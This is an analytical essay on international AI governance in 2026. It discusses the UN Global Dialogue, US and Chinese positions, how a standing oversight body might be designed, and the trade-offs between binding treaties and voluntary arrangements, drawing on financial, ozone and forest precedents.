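The International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, both products of the early summits, have lasted because people had the continuing job of running them, but nobody was responsible for following up on the promises companies made in Seoul, which included setting limits on severe risk. Frontier developers made two new promises in New Delhi, to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but neither concerned those limits.

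### The Global Dialogue in its first year

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has slightly more continuity than the summits. The UN General Assembly allowed it to meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss subjects from safe systems to human rights and open-source software. Each year two new co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Delegates do not negotiate a text at the meeting. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal space for exchanging practices and reviewing the UN Scientific Panel's evidence.

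Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that answers to governments will therefore face pressure to spend its time on capacity-building, even if the scientists and campaigners around it want something else.

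The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills needs sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
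- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, but the summary may overstate the agreement on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviews the delegations' statements and finds no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The omission doesn't mean the group opposes this, but a summary that nobody has to approve can report more agreement than the delegates expressed. *Dialogue as Governance* considers access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, the most likely subject for real commitments.

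Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the discussion of safety in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they call the meeting an important first step that found some common ground, but say that scientists and diplomats still work on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before the next session, a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments, and a trust fund to help poorer participants attend. Their complaint about the separate tracks is more convincing because, as organisers, they had reason to praise the event.

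Aneja and Gupta (2026) are harsher in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, objecting that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments and that speakers seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they described. The first is an objection to the mandate governments gave the Dialogue. The second is more damaging because speakers need no legal power to name who is responsible. Aneja and Gupta also describe the United States as absent or peripheral. It was present, but only at a working level, with White House adviser Katie Strickland speaking about adoption and economic growth.

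The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, started in October, so they have less than seven months to prepare. They must also lead consultations on "common understandings", which the first co-chairs did not have to do.

### What Washington, Beijing and smaller states want

The American government objects most to a central authority. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not hold back the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. Michael Kratsios repeated the objection at the Security Council the next day. According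 to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he wanted countries to make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology.

The United States has also made a proposal of its own. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered partnerships among free-market economies under the name "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, where 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth. The headline *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) is therefore fair about safety, but would overstate American isolation if applied to AI policy in general.

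The best argument for the American position is that voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but not an international secretariat. In a universal organisation, governments that censor their own citizens would also help write the standards. Both objections leave room for some cooperation, and the United States has signed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to an incident channel with China. It seems willing to join voluntary or narrow arrangements, but not to strengthen the UN.

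China accepts international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and is building its own organisation. In July, President Xi Jinping presented the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Its founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither account from Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, mentions testing models or reporting incidents.

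The organisation is not yet fully operating, so it is too early to call it a rival to the UN or an empty gesture. A fair test of its independence would be whether it ever publicly reports a serious safety failure in a Chinese model. Its members may not care much whether it does, if it brings them computing power and training.

Smaller states mostly want to avoid depending on either side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and its president praised China's leadership the next day. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries feared AI would move too fast for them ever to catch up (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs.

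Developing countries' demand for testing capacity is also about safety. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at the Dialogue said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because whoever has the computers decides which risks and languages to test. A government that cannot test a model has to take warnings about it on trust and cannot check a grade that seems unfair. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. A standing body could take a cheaper approach and let any member ask a safety institute to test a particular model in the member's own language.

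### Six choices for the designers

The first question is whether to admit every country. Many of the countries that wanted the Dialogue value the UN for its legitimacy, because it is the only place where every country can take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The world is trying to govern AI*. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that this inclusiveness also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Universal membership gives a public warning a wider audience and makes a bad grade harder to dismiss as one bloc's attack, but it also means that the likely targets of such criticism and their allies are members.

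A small group can share sensitive information and issue a private warning within hours. Countries outside the group may get that warning late, and will not trust grades they did not help set. Members of a small group may also lack commitment. In June 2026, G7 leaders left out of their texts the Hiroshima reporting framework that their own governments had created. For most functions, the best compromise is open membership with a small committee that has rotating seats for countries without frontier developers.

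AI companies already have access to political leaders. France invited AI executives to a working lunch at the G7 summit, and the AI for Good Global Commission includes chief executives alongside heads of state. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the September call by some twenty countries for an oversight body echoed a proposal from Anthropic. Camelli and de Mooij want companies included because they control most of the models and computing power, but warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as governments. Developers have information that a warning team needs, so they should help write technical definitions and the rules for confidential reports, but they should have no vote on whether to warn about their products or on anyone's grade.

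The host country controls visas and can put pressure on staff. In 1988 the UN General Assembly moved a debate from New York to Geneva because the United States had refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. A secretariat in New York or Shanghai could lose access to an expert whom the host disliked, such as one who had drafted a damaging finding. A country without a major developer is a safer base for graders. Technical staff could still work from small offices near the laboratories, where people who understand frontier models are easier to recruit.

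The UN has given its two AI bodies no new money. The General Assembly told the Secretariat to support them from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including from companies, provided the contributions are publicly disclosed. Disclosure lets outsiders look for bias, but it does not stop a donor from threatening to withdraw funding. *UN reaches consensus on AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, treats predictable money as a precondition for trust.

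Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest copying the trust fund of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which relies on voluntary payments. When the first Trump administration stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, European governments offered to fill the gap, so such a fund can survive the loss of a large donor if its budget is small and other donors care enough to replace the money. If a body names developers, multi-year commitments, a low limit on any one donor's share and a reserve covering a year's spending would weaken a donor's threat to withdraw. Developers' money is safest in training and travel funds, kept separate from the work of writing warnings or grades.

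Voting rules determine whether the target of a finding can block it. Consensus suits the standard itself, but not individual findings, because any ally of the accused could block them. World Trade Organization members adopt a dispute report unless they all agree to reject it. A standing body could adopt grades the same way, even though they, unlike the trade rulings, would create no legal duty. Majority voting would also work, but large coalitions could use it against unpopular countries.

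The sixth choice is how to staff the body. The UN Charter forbids UN officials from taking instructions from governments, and any body could adopt that rule. Specialists on loan from safety institutes and companies bring recent knowledge, but most will return to their employers and may not want to offend them. They can write technical guidance but should not work on findings about their own country or company. The head of the body should serve one long term, because a head who hopes for a second needs the votes of governments that may deserve a warning.

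### When one function damages another

An office that receives confidential reports and also accuses companies will probably end up with few reports. Suppose a company expects to gain 4 units by reporting a near miss, mainly because other companies will report theirs in return, but would lose 20 if the report reached the people who publish grades. It will report only if it thinks the chance of that is below 20%. A few well-publicised leaks, or just having the two teams work near each other, could push its estimate above that level.

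Separate staff and computer systems help one body both grade companies and take confidential reports from them, as does a rule that graders may never use a confidential report as evidence. Graders should still be free to act on the same facts if they find them elsewhere. Otherwise, a company could escape a bad grade by confessing first. Reports of a continuing danger are harder to handle. Before anyone files a report, the rules should explicitly allow staff to warn the people at risk without naming the company.

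A body that needs consensus can rarely publicly criticise its own members. FATF, for example, failed to agree on blacklisting Russia. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which also decides by consensus, published a list of uncooperative jurisdictions in November 2011 that named only Libya and Venezuela, neither of them a member. An AI body with the same rule would probably find it easiest to criticise the countries that matter least, those with no frontier developers.

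Dependence on money has a less visible effect, because outsiders don't see the original version of a warning that staff softened. A body that takes money from developers might say that "some models" have a weakness when only one company's model has it. Publishing the experts' draft beside the final warning, after a delay if the details are dangerous, would let outsiders look for such changes.

Convening governments and helping them can also conflict with exposing their failings. Ministers may stay away from a meeting where they expect a bad grade, and a body that helps a government build its testing institute may hesitate to fail that institute later. The same expert could be friendly in one role and strict in the other, but the government would have to believe that the expert could keep the roles separate.

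Some functions work better close together. Staff who receive incident reports may be the first to notice three similar near misses, and the staff who write warnings need to know at once. The first group can describe the pattern without naming the companies. Assessment and convening also fit together, as long as the diplomats who discuss a report cannot edit it.

### One body or several

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the usual model for combining functions without legal power. The G20 governments created it in April 2009, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. It has members from 24 countries and the EU, and consults others through regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements hosts its small secretariat in Basel. Members submit to peer reviews, which the FSB publishes. It also helps run confidential briefings for finance ministers, so one organisation can give private warnings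 and also publish reviews.

Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board has published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. National regulators use the list to identify which banks need more capital, so being named is not an accusation. A standing body on AI could likewise list the developers whose models need the closest testing, chosen by stated measures such as computing power and number of users. Companies would object much less to this than to a list of irresponsible developers.

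In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, adapted the model. The forum would have no treaty, because its designers expected American politicians to resist one. It would start with the G20's members and add any country, such as the United Arab Emirates, that is home to a developer above a threshold of computing power. Its members would agree on standards for national regulators to apply, and would then review one another. The designers wanted to include China partly to discourage it from gathering countries around other rules, which the Shanghai organisation may now do.

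Large AI companies would be full voting members of this forum, but governments together would have twice as many votes. Each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies its country had, with a minimum of one vote. If six American companies, three Chinese companies and one French company had one vote each, governments would share 20 votes. If ten countries without a qualifying company took one vote each, the United States would have six of the remaining votes, China three and France one.

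The American government and American companies would together hold 12 of the 30 votes. If publishing a finding required a two-thirds majority, they could block any finding against an American developer. The ten countries without a developer could not block a finding even if they all voted together. Weighted votes are therefore a poor way to decide on warnings or exposure, but they suit technical standards, which are useless unless the large developers adopt them.

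SCSP wanted governments to pay most of the budget in proportion to their votes, and companies to pay a smaller part according to their market value. In its example, the United States would owe 30% of the governments' contributions. This seems fair, but the government best able to block a finding could also do the most damage by leaving.

The financial model also depends on national regulators that already supervise banks and can apply the standards FSB members agree on. Few countries have an AI regulator with similar powers. The choice of the G20 as host is another obstacle, since the United States has been pressing the group, ahead of its leaders' meeting in Miami this month, not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, is friendlier to the idea, but the group works by consensus.

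The Carnegie Endowment's case for a regime complex of overlapping bodies fits these conditions better. Carnegie argues that treaties are slow, that governments need progress on several fronts at once, from scientific understanding to military uses, and that different subjects need different members. Climate policy has developed this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and coalitions of cities, but emissions have kept rising for most of that time. Carnegie also treats cyberspace as a warning of how badly such a system can fragment when the great powers disagree.

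If several bodies divide the work, someone has to coordinate them. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN could best serve as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a similar idea from the Geneva meeting, a "Dialogue of Dialogues". In practice, coordination would consist of routine tasks, such as making sure that all the bodies use the same reference number for the same incident and that each knows whom to call when it finds evidence of a danger that another body handles.

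The most important separation is between the office that receives confidential reports and the one that publishes grades. They should have different heads, budgets and buildings, and preferably belong to different organisations. The other functions can share a secretariat if each has its own rules on who takes part and what becomes public.

| Function | Suitable membership | Suitable publicity |
|---|---|---|
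| Assessment | Independent experts from all regions, with no government approval of the text | Full report, dissents and sources public |
| Early warning | A small group of officials who can act, with expert advisers and rotating seats | Private at first, with a shorter notice to every country the same day and publication by a set date |
| Incident reporting | Developers, safety institutes and any government that accepts the confidentiality rules | Reports confidential; lessons public without names |
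| Convening | All governments, with companies and civil society present but not voting | Main sessions public, technical sessions private |
| Peer review | Governments willing to undergo the same review themselves | Report public after the reviewed government has replied |
| Public exposure | Independent graders, with no votes for governments or companies | Standard, evidence, replies and all grades public |

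## What is gained and lost compared with binding rules

A body without binding rules could not make a developer hold back a dangerous model. Governments could give it that power by treaty, but treaties take longer to negotiate than non-binding agreements, and the countries that host the developers might refuse to join. Whether binding rules are worth the delay depends mostly on how much someone would gain by breaking them.

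### Degrees of legal force

Agreements can be hard in some respects and soft in others. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, use a scheme that Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and colleagues published in 2000. It grades an agreement by obligation (how firmly it binds the parties), precision (how exactly it sets out what they should do) and delegation (how far it lets a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply it). An agreement that is weak on any of the three is softer. World trade law comes closest to being hard on all of them.

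The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. But most of its duties are broad, and each government may choose how to apply them to private companies, so a government could comply without changing much. A voluntary standard, such as 30 days of outside testing before release, can be precise even though it has no legal force.

Abbott and Snidal argue that states tend to use hard law where they have much to gain from cooperating and where cheating is tempting and harmful. A legal promise is more credible because breaking it hurts a state's reputation more and because national courts can sometimes enforce it. But governments bargain harder over a binding text, lose some control over sensitive matters and find the rules difficult to change.

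Soft law is easier to negotiate than binding rules, and the parties can revise it as they learn, which suits subjects that nobody understands well yet. Companies and safety institutes can also sign a voluntary text, whereas normally only states join treaties. This matters more in AI than in most fields because a handful of companies decide when to release frontier models.

### What a good compliance record can hide

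Governments keep most of their treaties, even though they rarely face penalties for breaking them. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that breaches mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness rather than penalties. If they were right, a body without binding rules loses very little, because it can offer most of these remedies.

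Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which agreements to make, so high compliance may mean only that an agreement required little. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and is delighted to find that the orchestras still play few wrong notes, when they may simply have switched to easier music. SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%.

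Downs and his co-authors call an agreement "deep" if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each can retaliate if the other cheats. Retaliation lasting two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is plausible wherever each side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

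The promises that AI companies made at Seoul fit this pattern fairly well. Most signatories published a safety framework, which is easy to do. Pausing development unilaterally would have been much harder, and by July 2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to do so. Defenders of soft law say that parties can promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. That seems true of the wording, but these companies did not stick to their more ambitious promises. They may also have changed their minds about the risk, so the case is only suggestive.

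Making a rule binding does not by itself ensure compliance. From 1954 to 1978, a binding international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, yet Downs and colleagues report discharges of three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, so that crews would no longer fill oil tanks with seawater and pump it out. Port officials could look for the tanks and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. An AI rule that officials could check when a company tries to sell a model would likewise be easier to enforce than one about what happens inside the company's laboratory.

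A treaty does not automatically bring verification. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but its *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically, and the Americans failed to detect most of its violations.

However, Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a body without legal power. If the body's assessments convince a government that uncontrolled models threaten its security, that government no longer wants to cheat, so enforcement is unnecessary. They add that researchers know little about how to change preferences on purpose, so a designer should not count on this effect.

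A record of kept promises is a poor measure of success. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who distinguishes compliance (behaviour that matches the rule) from effectiveness (behaviour that the rule caused). For example, a developer that promised 60 days of outside testing and allowed 40 has not complied, but if it would otherwise have allowed 10, the promise still added 30 days of testing.

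### Speed and keeping up to date

Treaties are usually slow, but a crisis can speed them up, especially if a draft already exists. In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments drew on these guidelines to finish the nuclear notification treaty within months. A standing body on AI could prepare a short text on serious incidents now, even if no government is ready to sign it.

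Binding rules can also change quickly if the treaty provides for it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten existing limits without each country having to ratify the change. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments they agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all parties from September 1993.

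AI would put much more strain on such a procedure. Many proposals would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed threshold also covers less over time, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. One proposal would have governments meet every year to review the threshold, while other researchers would revise it every couple of months.

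Ten months would be too slow for that. A treaty could let technical experts move the threshold within limits that governments set, but the governments would then be accepting obligations they had not seen. A voluntary body can publish a new threshold in a week, though a developer that has just crossed it can ignore the change.

### Who has to take part

The UN Scientific Panel estimates that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel …*, 2026). An agreement that includes neither country can have more than 190 members and still fail to address most of the problem.

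Suppose that risk is proportional to computing power. A treaty that does not include the United States or China then covers a tenth of the total risk. If it halves the risk among its members, it removes 5% of the total. A voluntary scheme that covers everyone would match that by cutting risk by just 5%.

| Arrangement | Computing power covered | Risk cut among those covered | Total risk removed |
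|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty without the United States and China | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Voluntary scheme with every country | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Treaty between the United States and China only | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Treaty with every country | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A treaty with every country would remove ten times as much risk as the voluntary scheme, so a 10% chance of getting the treaty is worth as much, on average, as a voluntary scheme that is certain to happen. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should put most of their effort into voluntary measures, and someone who thinks it is 30% should be reluctant to give up on a treaty.

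Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model that is good at designing pathogens could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model to a country with little computing power. If much of the risk comes from the most careless developer, the success of a voluntary scheme depends mainly on whether that developer joins, and careful companies are the most likely to join.

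Companies may also move abroad to escape the treaty. If a fifth of the members' computing power moved, the treaty would cover 8% of total computing power and remove only 4% of the risk.

Trade can have the opposite effect. If the members let only compliant models into their markets, American and Chinese developers might apply the same safeguards to some of what they build. If they did so for half of those two countries' computing power, the treaty would in effect cover 55% of computing power and remove 27.5% of the risk. A treaty without the two leading countries is therefore worth much more if its members are large customers. It would be worth less than the table shows if its members cheated, as the navies of the 1920s did.

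Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states may set and enforce deeper rules than a large one, which could explain why agreements with many members tend to be shallow. They say they do not know whether states must choose between solving a problem and building a community. In AI the choice is awkward because a small group would most need the United States and China, which are among the hardest states to bring into a deep agreement.

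### Whether soft arrangements lead to hard ones

People who want to start with voluntary measures often point to the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". The treaty was legally binding but did not limit any chemical. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, it had obligation without much precision.

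The negotiators also agreed to meet again within two years to write a protocol with targets and deadlines, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Rich countries had to start cutting their use of CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, while developing countries had longer to comply. Every party reports its production of and trade in the controlled chemicals each year, and the parties ban trade in them with countries that have not joined. A fund set up in 1990 helps poorer countries pay for the change. By 2009 every country had joined.

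The protocol may have achieved less at first than its reputation suggests. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought it mainly recorded cuts that countries were already willing to make, and most of the early cuts came before ratification. Even with full compliance, the 1987 limits would have let atmospheric chlorine rise from about 3 parts per billion to about 9 by 2050. But the parties then tightened the limits repeatedly and extended them to more chemicals. The shallow agreement gave them a way to reach a deeper one, though they also had the fund and the trade ban to keep countries in it.

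Ozone was an easier problem than AI. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies could soon expect to sell substitutes. Governments have no equivalent substitute for frontier AI models, so giving them up would involve some loss.

Forests are the usual counterexample. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992 and adopted non-binding principles instead. In 2000 they created the UN Forum on Forests, which cannot bind anyone. At the forum's May 2026 session, its secretariat reported that the world was "moving in the right direction" but too slowly to meet its 2030 goals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). Voluntary contributions have fallen steeply. One participant thought a reputation as "a talk shop" might be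 one reason, according to IISD's *UN Forum Prepares for 2030 Review of International Arrangement on Forests*.

Critics say such forums help governments delay binding rules, because a minister can attend every year and tell voters that talks are under way. This is hard to prove, since many governments opposed a forest treaty before the UN Forum on Forests existed. Setting a deadline was not enough to produce a treaty. The forum's founders told it to consider a legal framework within five years, but in 2007 governments settled for another non-binding text.

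Shaffer and Pollack offer a better guide to which path a subject will take. They argue that soft and hard law build on each other when powerful states agree on what they want. When those states disagree, each promotes its own texts in whichever forum suits it, often to weaken rules it dislikes. Their evidence comes mainly from disputes between the United States and the EU, but the same could easily happen between the United States and China. AI would then be less likely to follow the ozone path, except on narrow subjects where both countries see a benefit, such as incident notices.

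The earlier figures can be used to estimate how much displacement would matter. Suppose a treaty with every country has a 20% chance. Without a voluntary scheme, the average reduction in risk is 10%. Adding a scheme that removes 5% of the risk until the treaty replaces it raises the average to 14%, provided the chance of a treaty stays the same. If the scheme makes leaders complacent and halves that chance to 10%, the average falls to 9.5%, slightly worse than having no scheme. The break-even point is about 11%, so the scheme could nearly halve the chance of a treaty and still be worth having.

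Governments could reduce the danger of delay by writing a date for the next negotiation into a soft agreement, as they did in Vienna. They could also specify what evidence would justify stronger rules. For instance, they could agree to open treaty talks if more than a quarter of frontier developers refuse outside testing in a given year. Governments could still decline to negotiate, but they would have to explain why.

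### Calls for something stronger

Since September 2025, scientists and governments have proposed several ways to go further, though not all of them would create legal duties. In the earliest proposal, more than 200 people, among them former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines, meaning limits that no AI system may cross. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described the United States and China as unlikely to slow down to adopt them. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

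Bans are attractive because they are short and people who disagree on other issues can still agree on them. But verifying them is difficult. If a government promised not to let AI design a biological weapon, another government would struggle to check whether it had kept that promise.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a fuller plan, called a conditional AI safety treaty. Safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation. A developer that wanted to exceed it would have to let a public institute examine the model's inner workings at intervals during development. If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and safety management, and cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used.

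For verification, governments would track chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres using satellite images and energy-use data, and allow inspections. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical of these methods. Monitoring devices inside chips are the least practical, because they need more research.

The treaty's designers accept that it would need both the United States and China to be effective. It would also rely heavily on safety tests. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so an order to pause would rest partly on judgement, and the government whose company was losing money would dispute it. Scholefield and colleagues expect that political support may come only after people see concrete harm, and recommend incident reporting partly for that reason. A non-binding body could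 start incident reporting long before anyone signs the treaty.

Political leaders have asked for less. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led a call originally signed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

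An institution could set standards and convene states without binding law. "Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors into data centres, and the signatories probably found the vagueness useful. Their most practical idea is the meeting that a threshold would trigger, since governments would not have to wait for a sympathetic country to chair the Security Council. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed when the text came out. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

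allAfrica lists what Guterres wants in the framework he requested at the Bridgetown summit in November: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. His deadline of a year is realistic for a text that is not meant to be a treaty, but governments could meet it by leaving "oversight" undefined.

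Governments can also bind companies through contracts, without a treaty. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados has little bargaining power alone, but a standing body could draft a standard clause for many governments to put into their contracts. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron proposed a similar condition on a larger scale. To gain access to markets, companies would have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

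### The case for voluntary national arrangements

The United States rejects a UN role in governing AI and prefers to make arrangements with its own companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

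At three months from signature to auditors, the accord is much faster than any treaty. It also reaches companies in the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power. On the earlier assumptions, an American scheme covering all of that power would need to cut risk by only about 7% to match a treaty among all countries except the United States and China. One government can correct a mistake without persuading 190 others.

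The accord also has weaknesses. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start without a common measure. The accord does not cover Chinese developers, who could gain from any delay it causes. A future president could drop it. Countries that use the models have no say in it, though a standing body could help with this by asking the companies to publish their audits in a common form that other governments can compare.

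Requests are also less voluntary when the government making them has other powers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models for nearly three weeks, other companies have reason to think carefully before refusing such requests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

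No international AI body has comparable power. The EU comes closest because its AI Act binds any company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. The act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The EU has postponed other parts of the act, so binding law can also give way to competitive pressure.

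### Turning soft findings into national law

A body without legal power can gain influence by writing rules that governments adopt. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has done this for decades. Its standards on how much capital banks must hold have no legal force until its members put them into national law. Most members eventually do, but they can be very late. They agreed on the last part of the Basel III rules in December 2017, but neither the EU nor the United States was applying it when it was due to start in January 2023.

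For AI, experts might find that models can now help attackers break into power grids. Safety institutes could then agree on a test for this ability, and the standing body could publish it with a suggested pass mark. European officials might accept the test as evidence that a developer has assessed its risks, the American government might use it when examining models before release, and smaller countries might include it in their purchasing contracts. A developer that failed would face consequences in several countries, although the body itself could not impose any.

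National adoption of a standing body's non-binding advice would work best for technical matters that officials need to settle anyway, such as definitions, thresholds and test methods. An official who can copy a sound international test saves months of work, and companies prefer one test to many. Adoption would work less well for a finding that a particular company behaved badly, because a court would want to examine the evidence itself.

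Success would also make the body's work more political. Shaffer and Pollack warn that a soft standard loses some flexibility once another institution attaches legal consequences to it. This happened to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary food standards. World trade rules that took effect in 1995 made a country's food-safety measures easier to defend if they followed Codex standards. That July the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The vote was close because the result could affect a trade dispute between the United States and the EU.

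An AI body should expect similar fights if governments start using its tests to decide which models companies may sell. It could separate the experts who design a test from the governments that decide what happens when a model fails. It could also publish the test's error rate, so that nobody assumes a model is dangerous because it fails by a small margin.

### When each approach is better

Soft law is the better choice when everyone gains by doing the same thing, when the science is changing quickly, or when the countries that matter most would refuse a treaty. It also suits problems caused by a lack of skill. For example, a government that fails to report an incident because it has no technical staff needs training more than punishment.

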